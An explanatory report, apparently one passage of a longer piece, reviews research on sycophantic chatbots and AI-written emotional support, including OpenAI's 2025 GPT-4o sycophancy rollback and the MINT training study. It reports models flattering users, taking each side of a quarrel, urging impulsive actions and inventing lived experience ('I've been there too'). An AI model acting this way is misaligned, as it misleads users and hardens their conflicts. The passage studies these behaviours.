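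In the most realistic experiment, 800 Americans recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. One version took their side and the other disapproved of what they had done. Those who heard agreement rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to repair the relationship, than those who met disapproval. In related experiments, people imagined being in a conflict, read a chatbot's reply and then wrote to the other person. Of those who read an agreeing reply, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who read a disapproving one.

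The effects came from the chatbot's agreement rather than its warmth, which suggests that a chatbot could keep most of its comforting manner without them. In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, a friendly, human-like tone did no more damage than a neutral, machine-like one. In another, people who were told that an AI had written the reply trusted it less, but it affected their judgement just as much.

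These experiments had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference in apologies may come from disapproval making people more contrite. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral comparison. In one test with 1,099 people, a single conversation with an agreeing chatbot did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Both results can be right, because blame isn't the same as willingness to apologise, but the effect of agreement compared with ordinary balanced advice is probably smaller than the effect Cheng and colleagues found.

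In a three-week study with 1,364 participants, Ibrahim and colleagues also had people discuss personal topics with a chatbot every other day. People who used the agreeing chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with others. They were also nearly as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family. Their intellectual humility didn't change.

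Agreement can also make people more certain. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues had 3,285 people discuss political topics with chatbots across three experiments. Short conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. People considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased. The chatbots' one-sided choice of facts caused the change in certainty, while their validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. If the same is true of personal quarrels, which nobody has shown, a chatbot could validate someone's hurt without hardening their opinion, as long as it didn't also argue their case.

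### Two sisters, one model

Suppose the woman whose sister left her off the wedding guest list asks a chatbot about it, and the sister asks the same model that evening. The woman describes an unopened letter, while her sister describes years of criticism that she didn't want to hear at her wedding. The model gives each of them a reply that suits her own account.

*ELEPHANT*, a benchmark of social sycophancy, gives a model both sides of a moral conflict in separate conversations. In 48% of cases, the models told both the person at fault and the person wronged that they were not in the wrong. That figure may be too high, because Wang checked the rewritten posts that present the other side and found that 52% had lost important details (*Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*). On the more faithful posts, the measured rate was 13 percentage points lower but still substantial.

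So the same model can push two people further apart by agreeing with each of them. This danger differs from everyone getting the same recommendation, and measuring the similarity of the replies would not reveal it. The letters that Cheng and colleagues collected allow a rough estimate of the effect. If each sister has a 75% chance of admitting fault, there is a 6% chance that neither does. If the model's agreement lowers each sister's chance to 50%, the chance that neither admits fault rises to 25%. This estimate extrapolates from imagined conflicts and assumes that the sisters decide independently. No experiment has had both parties to a real quarrel consult the same model.

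Friends also take sides, and each sister could find someone who agrees with her. The strangers on Reddit who serve as the human baseline have no loyalty to either. But the sisters could lose the advice of an aunt who hears both of them and tells each something unwelcome, which a chatbot that talks to them separately can't do.

The same default can cause trouble when two people need to do different things. If the model tells each sister to give the other some space, neither will write. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* cites an experiment with coordination games in which models kept making similar choices even when the payoffs rewarded different ones, while people learned to choose differently from each other. The games were very different from family life, but they suggest that two users of one model can't count on it to give them complementary advice.

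### When everyone's adviser changes at once

OpenAI changed the advice available to many people within two days when it released an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI admitted at the time that "a single default can't capture every preference".

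The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks these changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it, but a few expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

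Central control also let OpenAI correct the mistake quickly. The company changed the model's instructions on the Sunday night and restored the earlier version over the next two days, whereas nobody could correct the habits of millions of separate friends in a weekend. The shared change in the model's behaviour was observed, but we don't know how it affected people's lives. OpenAI's account contains no estimate of how many users quit a job or picked a fight because of it.

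The evidence of a shared reaction is more direct for updates that made chatbots less affectionate. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a study by Julian De Freitas and colleagues of 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two such updates. In February 2023, the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay, and the share of negative posts on its forum rose from 13% to 38%. When OpenAI replaced its earlier model with the reportedly cooler GPT-5 in August 2025, the share on the ChatGPT forum rose from 20% to 33%. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Of the posts expressing this kind of loss, 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

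These posts show that many people grieved over the same change at about the same time, which rarely happens with human friends. They don't show how common the reaction was, because people who post about a chatbot are likely to be unusually attached to it, and those who are upset have more reason to post. De Freitas also points out that the study measured language and made no clinical assessments.

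Effects on a whole community's decisions have only been inferred, and even their direction is unclear. Models that seldom suggest leaving might keep more couples together, including some who would be safer apart. Models that side with whichever partner is asking might make it harder for couples to reconcile. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to follow couples after both partners' conversations with the models.

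## Does AI-written comfort change how people support each other?

Chatbots could change how people comfort each other in three ways. A man whose friend has lost her father might ask a model to write or edit his condolences. He might write them himself in a style he has picked up from chatbots. Or his friend might be so used to a chatbot that answers at once and always validates her feelings that his clumsy message disappoints her. Researchers have studied the first in detail, though mostly with other kinds of writing. They have run one large experiment on the second and done very little research on the third.

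### What a rewrite removes

Suppose the man's draft reads, "cant stop thinking about your dad. he taught me to drive and never once shouted". If he asks a model to rephrase it, he might get, "I can't stop thinking about your father, who taught me to drive with such patience." The meaning is nearly the same, but the message no longer sounds like him.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much variety AI rewriting removes. The study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, draws on seven datasets with more than 880,000 texts. In one experiment, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer-science papers, all from before ChatGPT's release. The researchers scored each text's complexity by averaging five measures, including vocabulary richness and the distance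 between grammatically linked words, and compared the variance of the scores before and after rewriting.

Rewriting reduced the variance in these scores by 21 to 50%. Variance averages squared distances, so a text's typical distance from the average shrank by less, about 11 to 29%. The rewrites mostly kept the original meaning, with 87% scoring above 0.95 for similarity to the original. There were exceptions to the narrowing, such as a 23% rise in variance when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts. Lower variance here means fewer very plain or very elaborate texts, and doesn't show that the ideas in them became more alike.

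Rewriting also hides clues about who wrote a text. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to guess writers' traits from student essays, Facebook posts, reactions to news articles and speeches in the US Congress, then ran them on rewritten versions of the texts. The table gives the programs' F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Trait | Original text | Rewritten text | Chance | Share of the advantage over chance lost |
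|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 39% |
| Empathy | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 47% |
| Moral values | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 52% |
| Gender | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 36% |
| Political party | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 42% |
| Age group | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 85% |

The average fall of about six points is substantial because the programs were not much better than chance to begin with. Rewriting removed between a third and most of what they could infer about an author. However, the programs were trained only on original texts, and new ones trained on rewritten texts might recover some of the loss.

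The rewrites also made authors seem older, more concerned with morality and less empathic. In rating studies, readers usually rate model-written comfort as more empathic than people's, but they are judging how caring a message sounds. The programs instead looked for words that go with high scores on an empathy questionnaire, in only 57 people's reactions to news articles.

The journal's press summary, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), warns that rewriting could make it harder to find clues to people's mental health. This is plausible but goes beyond the data, which include no diagnoses. The trait in the data closest to mental health is neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and low mood, and its correlation with negative words was similar before (0.190) and after (0.199) rewriting. Some of the links that Sourati and colleagues describe as lost barely changed. For example, the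 correlation between extraversion and pronoun use fell only from 0.064 to 0.055, but that was enough to make it statistically insignificant.

The loss could still matter between friends, who know each other's habits far better than a program does. If a woman who normally writes long, funny messages suddenly sends three flat words, her friends can tell that something has changed. If she has a model polish those three words, they may not notice. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

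### Has everyday writing become more alike?

The rewriting experiment can't show how many people let models rewrite their messages. To look for an effect in the real world, Sourati and colleagues tracked public writing from January 2018: about 318,000 Reddit stories and 80,000 abstracts up to November 2024, and 380,000 local news articles up to November 2023. They computed the monthly variance of the complexity scores and used two tests to link its changes to ChatGPT.

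One test looks for a break when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. It models the variance $V$ in month $m$ as

$$V_m = a + b\,\text{Time}_m + c\,\text{Onset}_m + d\,\text{Post}_m$$

Here $b$ is the trend before the launch, $c$ is any sudden jump at the launch, and $d$ is the change in the trend afterwards. The estimate of $d$ was negative for all three kinds of writing. The abstracts had been growing more alike for years, and after the launch their variance fell nearly three times as fast. Variance in the Reddit stories didn't jump at the launch, but its trend bent downward. Variance in the news articles dropped sharply at the launch and then declined slightly.

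The other test, called a Granger test, checks whether earlier levels of AI use help predict the variance beyond what its own history predicts. A detection program estimated how much of each month's text AI had written. AI use helped predict the variance of the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not of the news articles.

Neither test can establish a cause, because the study has no comparison group of writing that AI could not have affected. Changes in who posts, a site's rules or writing fashions could also alter the trend. The immediate drop in the news articles is especially hard to attribute to ChatGPT, since few local reporters could have changed how they wrote within weeks. The Granger test on the Reddit stories is also fragile, because it uses 20 months of history from each series and so has to estimate about 40 coefficients from about 60 months of data.

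Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, give an example of how misleading such timing can be. Posts in six Reddit communities for idle curiosity fell by 18% after ChatGPT's launch, compared with hobby communities. But the same communities had been shrinking by roughly 18% a year before ChatGPT existed. They found this by repeating their analysis at 66 dates before the launch. Sourati and colleagues' test allows for a steady earlier trend, but running it at false launch dates would show how often a bend in the trend appears without AI.

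The trends point in the same direction as the rewriting experiment, so AI has probably contributed to them. They are weak evidence about comforting messages, though, because the three datasets contain stories, news and abstracts, and people may be less willing to use AI for a condolence letter than for an abstract.

### Suggested replies and borrowed words

Before ChatGPT, people already used machine-written phrases in personal messages by accepting the short replies that email and messaging programs suggest. In an experiment that Jess Hohenstein and colleagues published in 2023, pairs of people discussed a policy question by text, some with suggested replies. The suggestions made people write faster and use more positive emotional language, and their partners felt closer to them. But partners who suspected them of using the suggestions rated them worse.

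Hiromu Yakura and colleagues found that some words that AI models favour, such as "delve" and "meticulous", also became more common in transcripts of academic talks on YouTube after ChatGPT's release. Speakers may have absorbed ChatGPT's vocabulary. Some may instead have read from scripts that ChatGPT had edited, in which case the words don't reflect a change in how they talk.

Neither finding is strong evidence about the language of comfort. An equivalent study would count phrases such as "that sounds incredibly hard" in phone calls or private messages between friends, but records of these are scarce because people reasonably keep them private. Even a clear rise would be hard to attribute to chatbots, because therapists, self-help books and social media were spreading the same phrases long before chatbots did.

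A person may also borrow a model's reasoning along with its words. The review *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that earlier technologies mainly helped people store and look up information, while language models take part in the reasoning itself. If the man asks a model what to write to his friend, the model's answer may make her grief the subject before he remembers the driving lessons.

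### Can a model teach people to comfort better?

A study by Kumar and colleagues provides the best evidence that people learn from AI models, and also the evidence most favourable to the models. In the study, 968 Americans each held three four-minute conversations with a simulated partner in trouble. After each of the first two conversations, participants received written feedback from an AI coach, a short video of a human communication coach, both, or neither.

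Many participants needed the help more than they realised. They seem to have cared about their partners without knowing how to show it. After their conversations, 87% thought they had shown at least "quite a bit" of understanding, but a model's scores for the conversations supported this in only 9% of cases. How empathic participants considered themselves had almost no relation to how well they did.

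| Training | Gain over no training, in standard deviations | Participants who reliably improved |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.9% |
| Videos | 0.55 | 9.0% |
| AI coach | 0.98 | 21.6% |
| Both | 1.26 | 26.3% |

Participants coached by the AI validated feelings more, asked more questions and gave less advice, without writing more. A model scored the conversations on the same six behaviours that the coach taught, which may have inflated the gains. But in a separate test, 150 people also tended to prefer the higher-scoring conversations. Kumar and colleagues estimate from these choices that an observer would prefer a coached participant's later conversation to an earlier one about two times in three. The experiment can't show whether the improvement lasts beyond the session or helps a real friend.

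AI editing of people's supportive replies has worked too. HAILEY is a program that suggests changes to a supportive reply while someone is writing it. In 2023, Ashish Sharma and colleagues published a randomised trial of it with 300 members of TalkLife, an online peer-support platform. Replies written with HAILEY were about 20% more empathic, and the gain was roughly twice as large among members who said they found it hard to give support. *PEERPEN* (Kim, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites another test, in which people preferred a model's revision of a supportive reply to the original 82% of the time.

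For someone in distress, these gains could be more valuable than a better chatbot because the comfort still comes from a person. *AI can be more comforting than a person* (CNA, 2026), written by psychology researchers, takes this view and argues that careful use of AI could help people support one another better.

#### Do coached people sound alike?

If one coach teaches thousands of people the same skills, they may all start to comfort others in the same way. Kumar and colleagues checked for this by comparing each participant's messages with those of others who had the same kind of training. They used the same novelty scores they had used for models.

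By the third conversation, novelty was 0.011 lower with the AI coach than with no training, a difference that could be due to chance. It was 0.015 lower with the videos and 0.024 lower with both, and these two differences were statistically significant. All three differences were small, and even the combined training moved people only about a tenth of the way towards the models' level. The videos featured a human coach and reduced novelty at least as much as the AI coach did, so any kind of teaching may cause a little convergence.

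Participants rarely copied the coach word for word. A complete phrase that it had recommended appeared in 1.3% of the conversations with the AI coach alone. Three-word fragments, such as "it sounds like" and "tell me more", appeared in about a quarter, but many people use these without coaching. A program that detects AI-written text flagged 6% of 50 sampled conversations from AI-coached participants and 14% of 50 from people who had no training. With samples this small, the difference could easily be chance, but the results don't suggest that coaching made people write like a model.

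Kumar and colleagues also looked for the comforting template, which usually moves on to advice. It appeared in 13.0% of first conversations, before AI coaching, and 12.6% of third conversations, after coaching. This is a weak test because about a quarter of the coach's feedback discouraged giving advice. If everyone learned to validate a feeling and then ask a question, their conversations would share a form that this template doesn't capture.

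After one session, any such shift was modest. Validation's share of what people wrote, for example, rose by only three or four percentage points. Months of practice with the same coach might have a larger effect, but nobody has measured that. Losing some of the variety would do no harm, since untrained people's messages included remarks like "You just need to move on".

### What members of a support group give each other

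AI-written comfort and human comfort meet most directly in online support groups. *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (Sim, Lee and Choo, 2025) describes peer support as mutual help between people with shared lived experience, where that experience counts as expertise. A language model has no such experience and can't need help in return.

The value of lived experience is clearest in the forums for dementia caregivers that Goel and colleagues studied. They sorted 1,000 replies by purpose, and the largest group (26%) described how a family had dealt with doctors, care homes, insurers or lawyers. Others described living with grief (19%), explained what had worked at home (18%) or showed that the writer had been in the same situation (16%). One caregiver warned that turning off the stove had seemed enough to keep a mother with dementia safe, until she found another way to use it.

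When Goel and colleagues asked models to reply as peers, the replies kept the subject of such stories but left out most of their content. They mentioned dangers without examples of people who had faced them, and suggested calling a social worker without describing what happens next. They kept more of the reassurance. A model's reply can reassure a tired daughter that needing help doesn't make her a failure, but the model can't add that it once felt the same.

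Some AI replies included claims of personal experience that the models didn't have. A small Llama model wrote "I've been there too" before giving advice about mealtimes. Other replies used the phrase "many caregivers have shared with me", which suggests years of listening to caregivers. GPT-4o-mini more often wrote that many caregivers share these feelings, which is equally warm without inventing a past. Goel and colleagues don't report how often the false claims appeared, and they had asked the models to write as peers, so ordinary chatbots presumably make fewer of them. On a forum, such a claim could do practical harm if a reader trusted a remark about medication because its author seemed to have nursed a parent.

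The empathy researcher Anat Perry argues in a Nautilus article that a chatbot can take someone's perspective and express a wish to help, but can't share a feeling, because that depends on having lived.

Mutual obligation is harder to measure but may matter as much to a group's survival. A man who gets answers about his wife's diagnosis in March can answer someone else's question in October. The group depends on enough people doing this, and the psychologist who led the Canadian trial of texting with strangers suspects that giving support may help them too. If the man had asked a chatbot instead, he might have got a quicker and better-organised answer, but he would have owed nobody anything, and the next person with the same question would have found no discussion to read.

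### Writing tools inside the group

A tool that helps members write could in principle keep both the shared experience and the obligation. Kim and colleagues built one, called PeerPen, into a copy of Reddit's comment page. One button drafts a reply to a post. Another suggests changes to the user's own reply, and the user can accept or ignore each change. Fifteen people tried it on real posts from mental-health communities and then gave interviews.

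Eight of the 15 participants normally only read posts in such communities, largely because they felt uncomfortable writing replies. Several of them said the tool made them more willing to answer. One participant had been afraid of saying the wrong thing and found a draft useful as a "launch pad". If many silent readers felt this way, writing tools could bring new helpers with new experiences into a group. That would increase the variety of support even if each reply sounded a little more standard.

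The order of work affected whether people felt a reply was their own. Those who wrote first and then asked for suggestions tended to describe a collaboration, and one called it an even split. Some who started from the tool's draft felt like proofreaders. Participants also found some drafts generic, and two said they would have drawn on their own experiences, which the tool didn't have.

The participants' larger worries were about the whole community. One predicted "very monotonous responses" if everyone on Reddit used the same tool. Others expected what Kim and colleagues call authorship spillover, in which people who know that such a tool exists start to doubt replies written without it. Hohenstein's experiment gives this worry some support, since suspicion alone lowered people's ratings of their partners. But the PeerPen participants were predicting what would happen, and 12 of the 15 were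 aged 19 to 24. The study did not ask the people who wrote the posts how they would feel about the replies.

PeerPen's training is another reason to expect monotony. Its models learned first from exchanges on r/SuicideWatch, Reddit's forum for people at risk of suicide, and then, through direct preference optimization, from pairs of replies ranked by members' votes. Because preference tuning can amplify small preferences, a community that slightly favours one kind of reply could end up with a tool that rarely suggests any other, though nobody has tested PeerPen for this.

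#### Trained supporters and professionals

Sim and colleagues studied more experienced helpers. Twelve trained peer supporters each chatted for about half an hour with a simulated client in distress while a model suggested replies. Nine used at least one suggestion, and on average the 12 adopted about 29% of them. Of the 36 uses, 21 involved small changes, nine combined several suggestions and only six were word for word. Three participants complained that the suggestions sounded generic or "textbook", and one regular user of AI tools avoided the suggestions entirely because the style didn't fit.

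These supporters therefore filtered the model's language before passing it on. The more experienced ones relied on it slightly less, but a sample of 12 is too small to show that this holds generally. Novices, tired volunteers and people in a hurry might edit less.

Six mental-health professionals then reviewed recordings of the conversations. They repeatedly faulted the supporters for missing signs of distress and giving advice too early, so some of the variety in human support consists of mistakes that a good tool could prevent. However, the professionals were applying the standards of their own work. The tool also drew on counselling, including motivational interviewing, which helps people find their own reasons to change. If peer supporters learn to meet professional standards by using professional phrases, a person who has found counsellors distant may find that peer supporters sound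 the same.

### Are support groups filling with AI text, or losing members?

The available counts suggest that AI-written text had not become common on support forums by the end of 2024. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, searched for machine-written text in 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024. Its share was usually small but reached 8.5% of the comments they tested in r/teenagers in February 2023. They found very little in r/SuicideWatch and r/mentalhealth and suggest that these communities' norms encourage people to write for themselves.

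According to the paper's summary, machine-written text is more common in "social support" communities, a category that also includes forums for fashion advice and motivational quotes. The category's highest share of AI text, 7.7%, was in r/malefashionadvice. The AI text was warmer and more complimentary than people's writing and got about as many votes, so readers were not rejecting it.

The search could easily have missed AI-written comfort. La Cava and colleagues tested only comments of at least 250 tokens (roughly 190 words), about a quarter of the total. Members' replies in the forums that Saha and colleagues studied averaged only 77 words, so a typical comforting comment was too short to test. The search also labelled a text as machine-written only with near certainty, and it would probably miss a reply that a person drafted and a model only polished.

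AI could also reduce how much people take part in online communities. Some earlier studies found that posting in question-and-answer and advice communities dropped by 8 to 25% after ChatGPT's release, while others found no drop. Ibrahim and Zaki compared 26 communities for practical questions, such as legal and medical ones, with 90 hobby communities. Posts in the practical communities rose by about 5% relative to the hobby communities, and the data rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4%. The share of AI-written posts grew by only two or three percentage points more in the practical communities, too little to hide the declines reported in earlier studies. Comments showed no such increase.

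This is reassuring about practical questions but less informative about comfort. Ibrahim and Zaki also tracked 29 communities where people mainly want support from another person, such as r/GriefSupport. People who want recognition from others may keep coming to these communities, since a machine can't give it. But people with something shameful to confess may prefer a machine that won't judge them, in which case the most personal groups would shrink first. Trends in the practical and support communities were already diverging before ChatGPT, so Ibrahim and Zaki decline to say which prediction is right.

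Ibrahim and Zaki's main comparison also ends in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's launch, when far fewer people were taking their troubles to it than now. A group could also keep the same number of posts while losing the experienced members who used to answer them, and post counts wouldn't show the loss. Detecting it would require following individual accounts, which Ibrahim and Zaki chose not to do because it could expose people in grief, abuse-survivor and crisis communities.

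Communities can also set rules. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026), a paper on norms and AI-generated support in online health communities, cites a survey of Reddit which found that rules about AI content were less common in social support communities than in those for art or celebrities. Many support groups may not have needed such rules yet. A ban would be hard to enforce on short comments, and it could exclude members who use AI because they struggle to write. AI-written text can also be useful in these groups, since another study the paper cites found that reading it can reduce stigma around opioid addiction.

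### What people come to expect from friends

The third route doesn't depend on people sending each other AI-written messages. A woman who talks to a chatbot every night about her divorce might find her brother less supportive by comparison when he replies the next morning, gets a detail wrong and changes the subject. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night*, found that Reddit users who discussed their mental health with ChatGPT often preferred it to human support because it was always available, seemed knowledgeable and didn't judge them. People who post about ChatGPT are likely to be more enthusiastic about it than other users, and the study could not track how they treated their friends afterwards.

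The closest thing to a test is the three-week study in which people who used an agreeing chatbot became slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who used a neutral one. This fits the idea of rising expectations, but the chatbots differed in how much they agreed with people, so the result doesn't show that the ordinary comforting template has the same effect. The study also measured general satisfaction, not whether people wanted more validation from their friends.

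Chatbots may also help people turn to each other for support. Some users in Jung and colleagues' study had ChatGPT help them prepare for difficult conversations or therapy sessions. The woman might use a chatbot to work out and rehearse what she wants to tell her brother, and then explain more clearly what she needs from him.

People could even come to expect comfort that sounds less like a chatbot. If they start to see polished sympathy as a sign that nobody took the trouble to write, the man's unpunctuated message about the driving lessons may mean more to his friend than a graceful one. The PeerPen interviews contain hints of this. One participant, a community moderator, thought that a person in crisis who discovered that a reply came from AI would conclude that the sender couldn't be bothered to write. Another would use the tool to answer an anonymous stranger but not someone they knew.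 If most people feel the same way, AI-written comfort will spread mainly among strangers online, who know too little about each other's usual style to recognise it.

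## Can chatbots' support be made more varied without making it worse?

Developers can make a chatbot's support less repetitive. One small model trained to change its tactics from turn to turn repeated itself less, and another model rated its replies as more empathic. Nobody has tested whether this kind of training helps people in distress, or whether it makes replies to different people less alike.

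### What should vary and what should stay the same

Random variety would probably make support worse. In the invented population from earlier, where 60% of people want sympathy and 40% want advice, a chatbot that always sympathised would average 3.8 out of 5. One that picked at random, sympathising with 60% of people and advising 40%, would give people what they wanted only 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$) and average 3.56.

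The aim is therefore to fit support better to the person, the moment and the culture. On Monday a widower may want to talk about how he met his wife, and on Friday he may want help with the pension forms. A Romanian family may expect a reply to mention the memorial service, which Claude's Romanian replies left out.

Some parts of a reply should not vary. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests into eight categories by which differences a user would find meaningful. A question with one correct answer calls for no variety. A mathematics problem allows different methods but the same result, and a request for advice calls for different views. A single message of distress can contain several kinds of request. If the grieving writer also asks whether two sleeping pills are safe to take together, everyone should get the same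 answer about the pills, but the advice about the brother can differ.

The taxonomy has no category for crisis guidance, so the case for keeping such guidance uniform rests on argument. If 99 out of 100 replies tell a suicidal person how to get help and one offers a poem instead, that one is a failure, however original. The wording and warmth can still vary. Chatbots should also always be honest about being AIs. This rules out personal stories, which account for much of the variety in human comfort, so a chatbot probably shouldn't match the full range of human support.

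### Rewarding a change of tactic

Zhan and colleagues measured how often chatbots repeat a tactic in consecutive turns, and they also developed a training method to reduce it. They call it MINT, for Multi-turn Inter-tactic Novelty Training. It is a form of reinforcement learning that works as follows:

1. The model reads a conversation up to a message from the person seeking support and writes eight candidate replies.
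2. A program labels the tactics in every sentence of each candidate, which gives the candidate's mix of tactics.
3. A formula measures how far this mix is from the mix in the supporter's previous turn.
4. A separate model scores each candidate's quality. Its developers trained it on more than 36,000 pairs of counselling replies.
5. The training program adds the two scores, lowers the total for long replies, and adjusts the model to make the candidates that beat the group's average more probable.

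The formula in the third step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appears in preference tuning. If tactic $k$ has share $P_k$ in the previous turn and $Q_k$ in the new one, the divergence is

$$D(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_{k=1}^{10} Q_k\ln\frac{Q_k}{P_k}$$

Zhan and colleagues add 0.1 to the count of every tactic before calculating this value, which would otherwise be infinite if the new turn used a tactic that the previous turn lacked.

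Suppose a chatbot's last reply to the woman with the estranged sister had one sentence of validation and one of advice. The adjusted counts are 1.1 for each of these tactics and 0.1 for each of the other eight, for a total of 3. Validation and advice each have a share of 0.367, and every other tactic has a share of 0.033.

If the next reply validates and advises again, the mix is the same and the divergence is 0. If it expresses sorrow and asks a question instead, each new tactic contributes $0.367 \ln 11 \approx 0.88$ and each abandoned one contributes $0.033 \ln(1/11) \approx -0.08$. The total is

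$$2 \times (0.88 - 0.08) = 1.60$$

A reply that keeps the validation but swaps the advice for a question scores half as much, 0.80.

The divergence doesn't measure whether a change is useful, so a quality score is also needed. Zhan and colleagues write that their design credits variation only when the reply is supportive, but their algorithm is less strict. It rescales quality and divergence so that the lowest of the eight candidates on each gets 0 and the highest gets 1, then adds the two scores. A candidate with the lowest quality and the highest divergence therefore ties with one that has the highest quality and the lowest divergence. The formula also compares each reply only with the one before it, so a model could earn a high score by repeatedly alternating between the same two mixes.

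### What the trained models gained

Zhan and colleagues trained the two small Qwen3 models described earlier, which have 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Another model then rated the replies for empathy from 1 to 5.

| Training | Tactics per turn, 4B | Stickiness, 4B | Empathy, 4B | Tactics per turn, 1.7B | Stickiness, 1.7B | Empathy, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
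| None | 4.65 | 0.57 | 3.75 | 4.49 | 0.51 | 3.60 |
| Quality alone | 6.58 | 0.67 | 4.62 | 6.43 | 0.65 | 4.42 |
| Quality and change from the last turn | 4.67 | 0.42 | 4.67 | 5.04 | 0.51 | 4.54 |
| Quality and many tactics in one turn | 8.83 | 0.86 | 3.49 | 8.57 | 0.86 | 3.56 |
| All three rewards | 7.73 | 0.72 | 4.08 | 6.77 | 0.64 | 4.25 |

The best version of MINT rewards both quality and change from the last turn. It lowered stickiness on the larger model from 0.57 to 0.42 and raised empathy from 3.75 to 4.67. On the smaller model, it raised empathy but left stickiness at 0.51.

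The quality reward produced nearly all of the gain in empathy, since it raised the larger model to 4.62 by itself. But training for quality alone also made both models repeat tactics more. The reward for change mainly prevented this side effect. With it added, the smaller model repeated tactics as often as before training, and the larger model repeated them less.

The side effect seems to come from longer replies. For the larger model trained on quality alone, the stickiness expected by chance (estimated as before, by dividing tactics per turn by ten) is 0.66, close to the measured 0.67. Its replies had grown from 75 words to 205, which left more room for every tactic. The strongest evidence that the method works as intended is that the best MINT version of the larger model used as many tactics per turn as the untrained model but repeated them less often, so it must have learned to choose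 tactics differently.

Rewarding many tactics within one turn made the replies worse. The judge also rated how far each reply shifted attention to the supporter, through phrases such as "When this happened to me." On the larger model, this rating rose from 1.08 to 4.23 out of 5. A model rewarded for using as many of the ten tactics as possible will eventually use self-disclosure, which a chatbot can't do honestly. Developers could avoid this by leaving self-disclosure out of the rewarded tactics.

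On the larger model, the best version raised the average rating for encouraging the person to say more from 1.64 to 4.86 out of 5, and lowered the rating for unsolicited advice from 2.01 to 1.11. This is probably an improvement, since the usual template lacks questions. But it also created a new repeated pattern, because nearly every reply strongly invited the person to continue, which some people would find tiring.

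#### Weaknesses of the test

The judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Its ratings agreed with the median of three human experts about as closely as the two most similar experts agreed with each other. But that check used turns written by people, which averaged 21 words, while the best MINT replies averaged about 170, so the judge may be less reliable on those replies. The same labelling program also supplied the training reward and measured the final stickiness, so the models may partly have learned to write sentences that the program labels differently.

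The models also only continued existing human conversations, so the people seeking help never responded to what the models wrote. Zhan and colleagues did not try live conversations because asking people to share painful experiences with an experimental system would need careful safeguards.

Testing with simulated help-seekers could be an intermediate step. *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026) describes a simulator with 300 test profiles that holds conversations of up to 20 turns, so the supporter's replies affect what comes next. These conversations could show whether a model trained with MINT keeps varying its tactics, but not whether its support makes real people feel better.

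### Asking for variety

One prompt reduced repetition about as much as training did. Zhan and colleagues gave the untrained models definitions of the ten tactics, a record of the tactics used in each earlier turn, and an instruction to prefer ones not yet used. Stickiness fell to 0.40 on both models, while empathy rose to 3.89 on the smaller model and hardly changed on the larger one (3.78). A developer who only wants less repetition may therefore not need to retrain the model, although a program would have to label the tactics during the conversation. The larger model also talked about itself somewhat more with this prompt, a milder form of the self-disclosure problem.

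Verbalized sampling did less well. In this method, a model writes several answers and estimates a probability for each, and a program picks one at random, weighted by those estimates. With five candidates and no information about tactics, stickiness fell to about 0.4 on both models, but empathy also fell, from 3.75 to 3.51 on the larger model and from 3.60 to 3.22 on the smaller one. Zhan and colleagues suspect the method needs larger models. Their version also discarded any candidate with an estimated probability below 0.12, which may have removed some of the more unusual replies.

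A request for "different" answers also doesn't specify what kind of difference matters. Jain and colleagues instead have the model classify the request and then add an instruction for that category. For creative writing, for example, the instruction is to vary tone, genre and point of view. To test their categories, they had 22 people judge whether pairs of answers differed meaningfully. Ratings from models that used the categories correlated more closely with these people's judgments (0.93) than comparisons of embeddings did (0.81).

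The method could work for emotional support if the instruction named the differences that matter, such as whether the chatbot listens, asks questions, gives advice or offers another view of the situation. It would still need a way to choose among the candidate replies. Picking one at random has the problem described above, and showing a grieving person five replies would leave them to do the choosing.

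#### Can prompts undo what training did?

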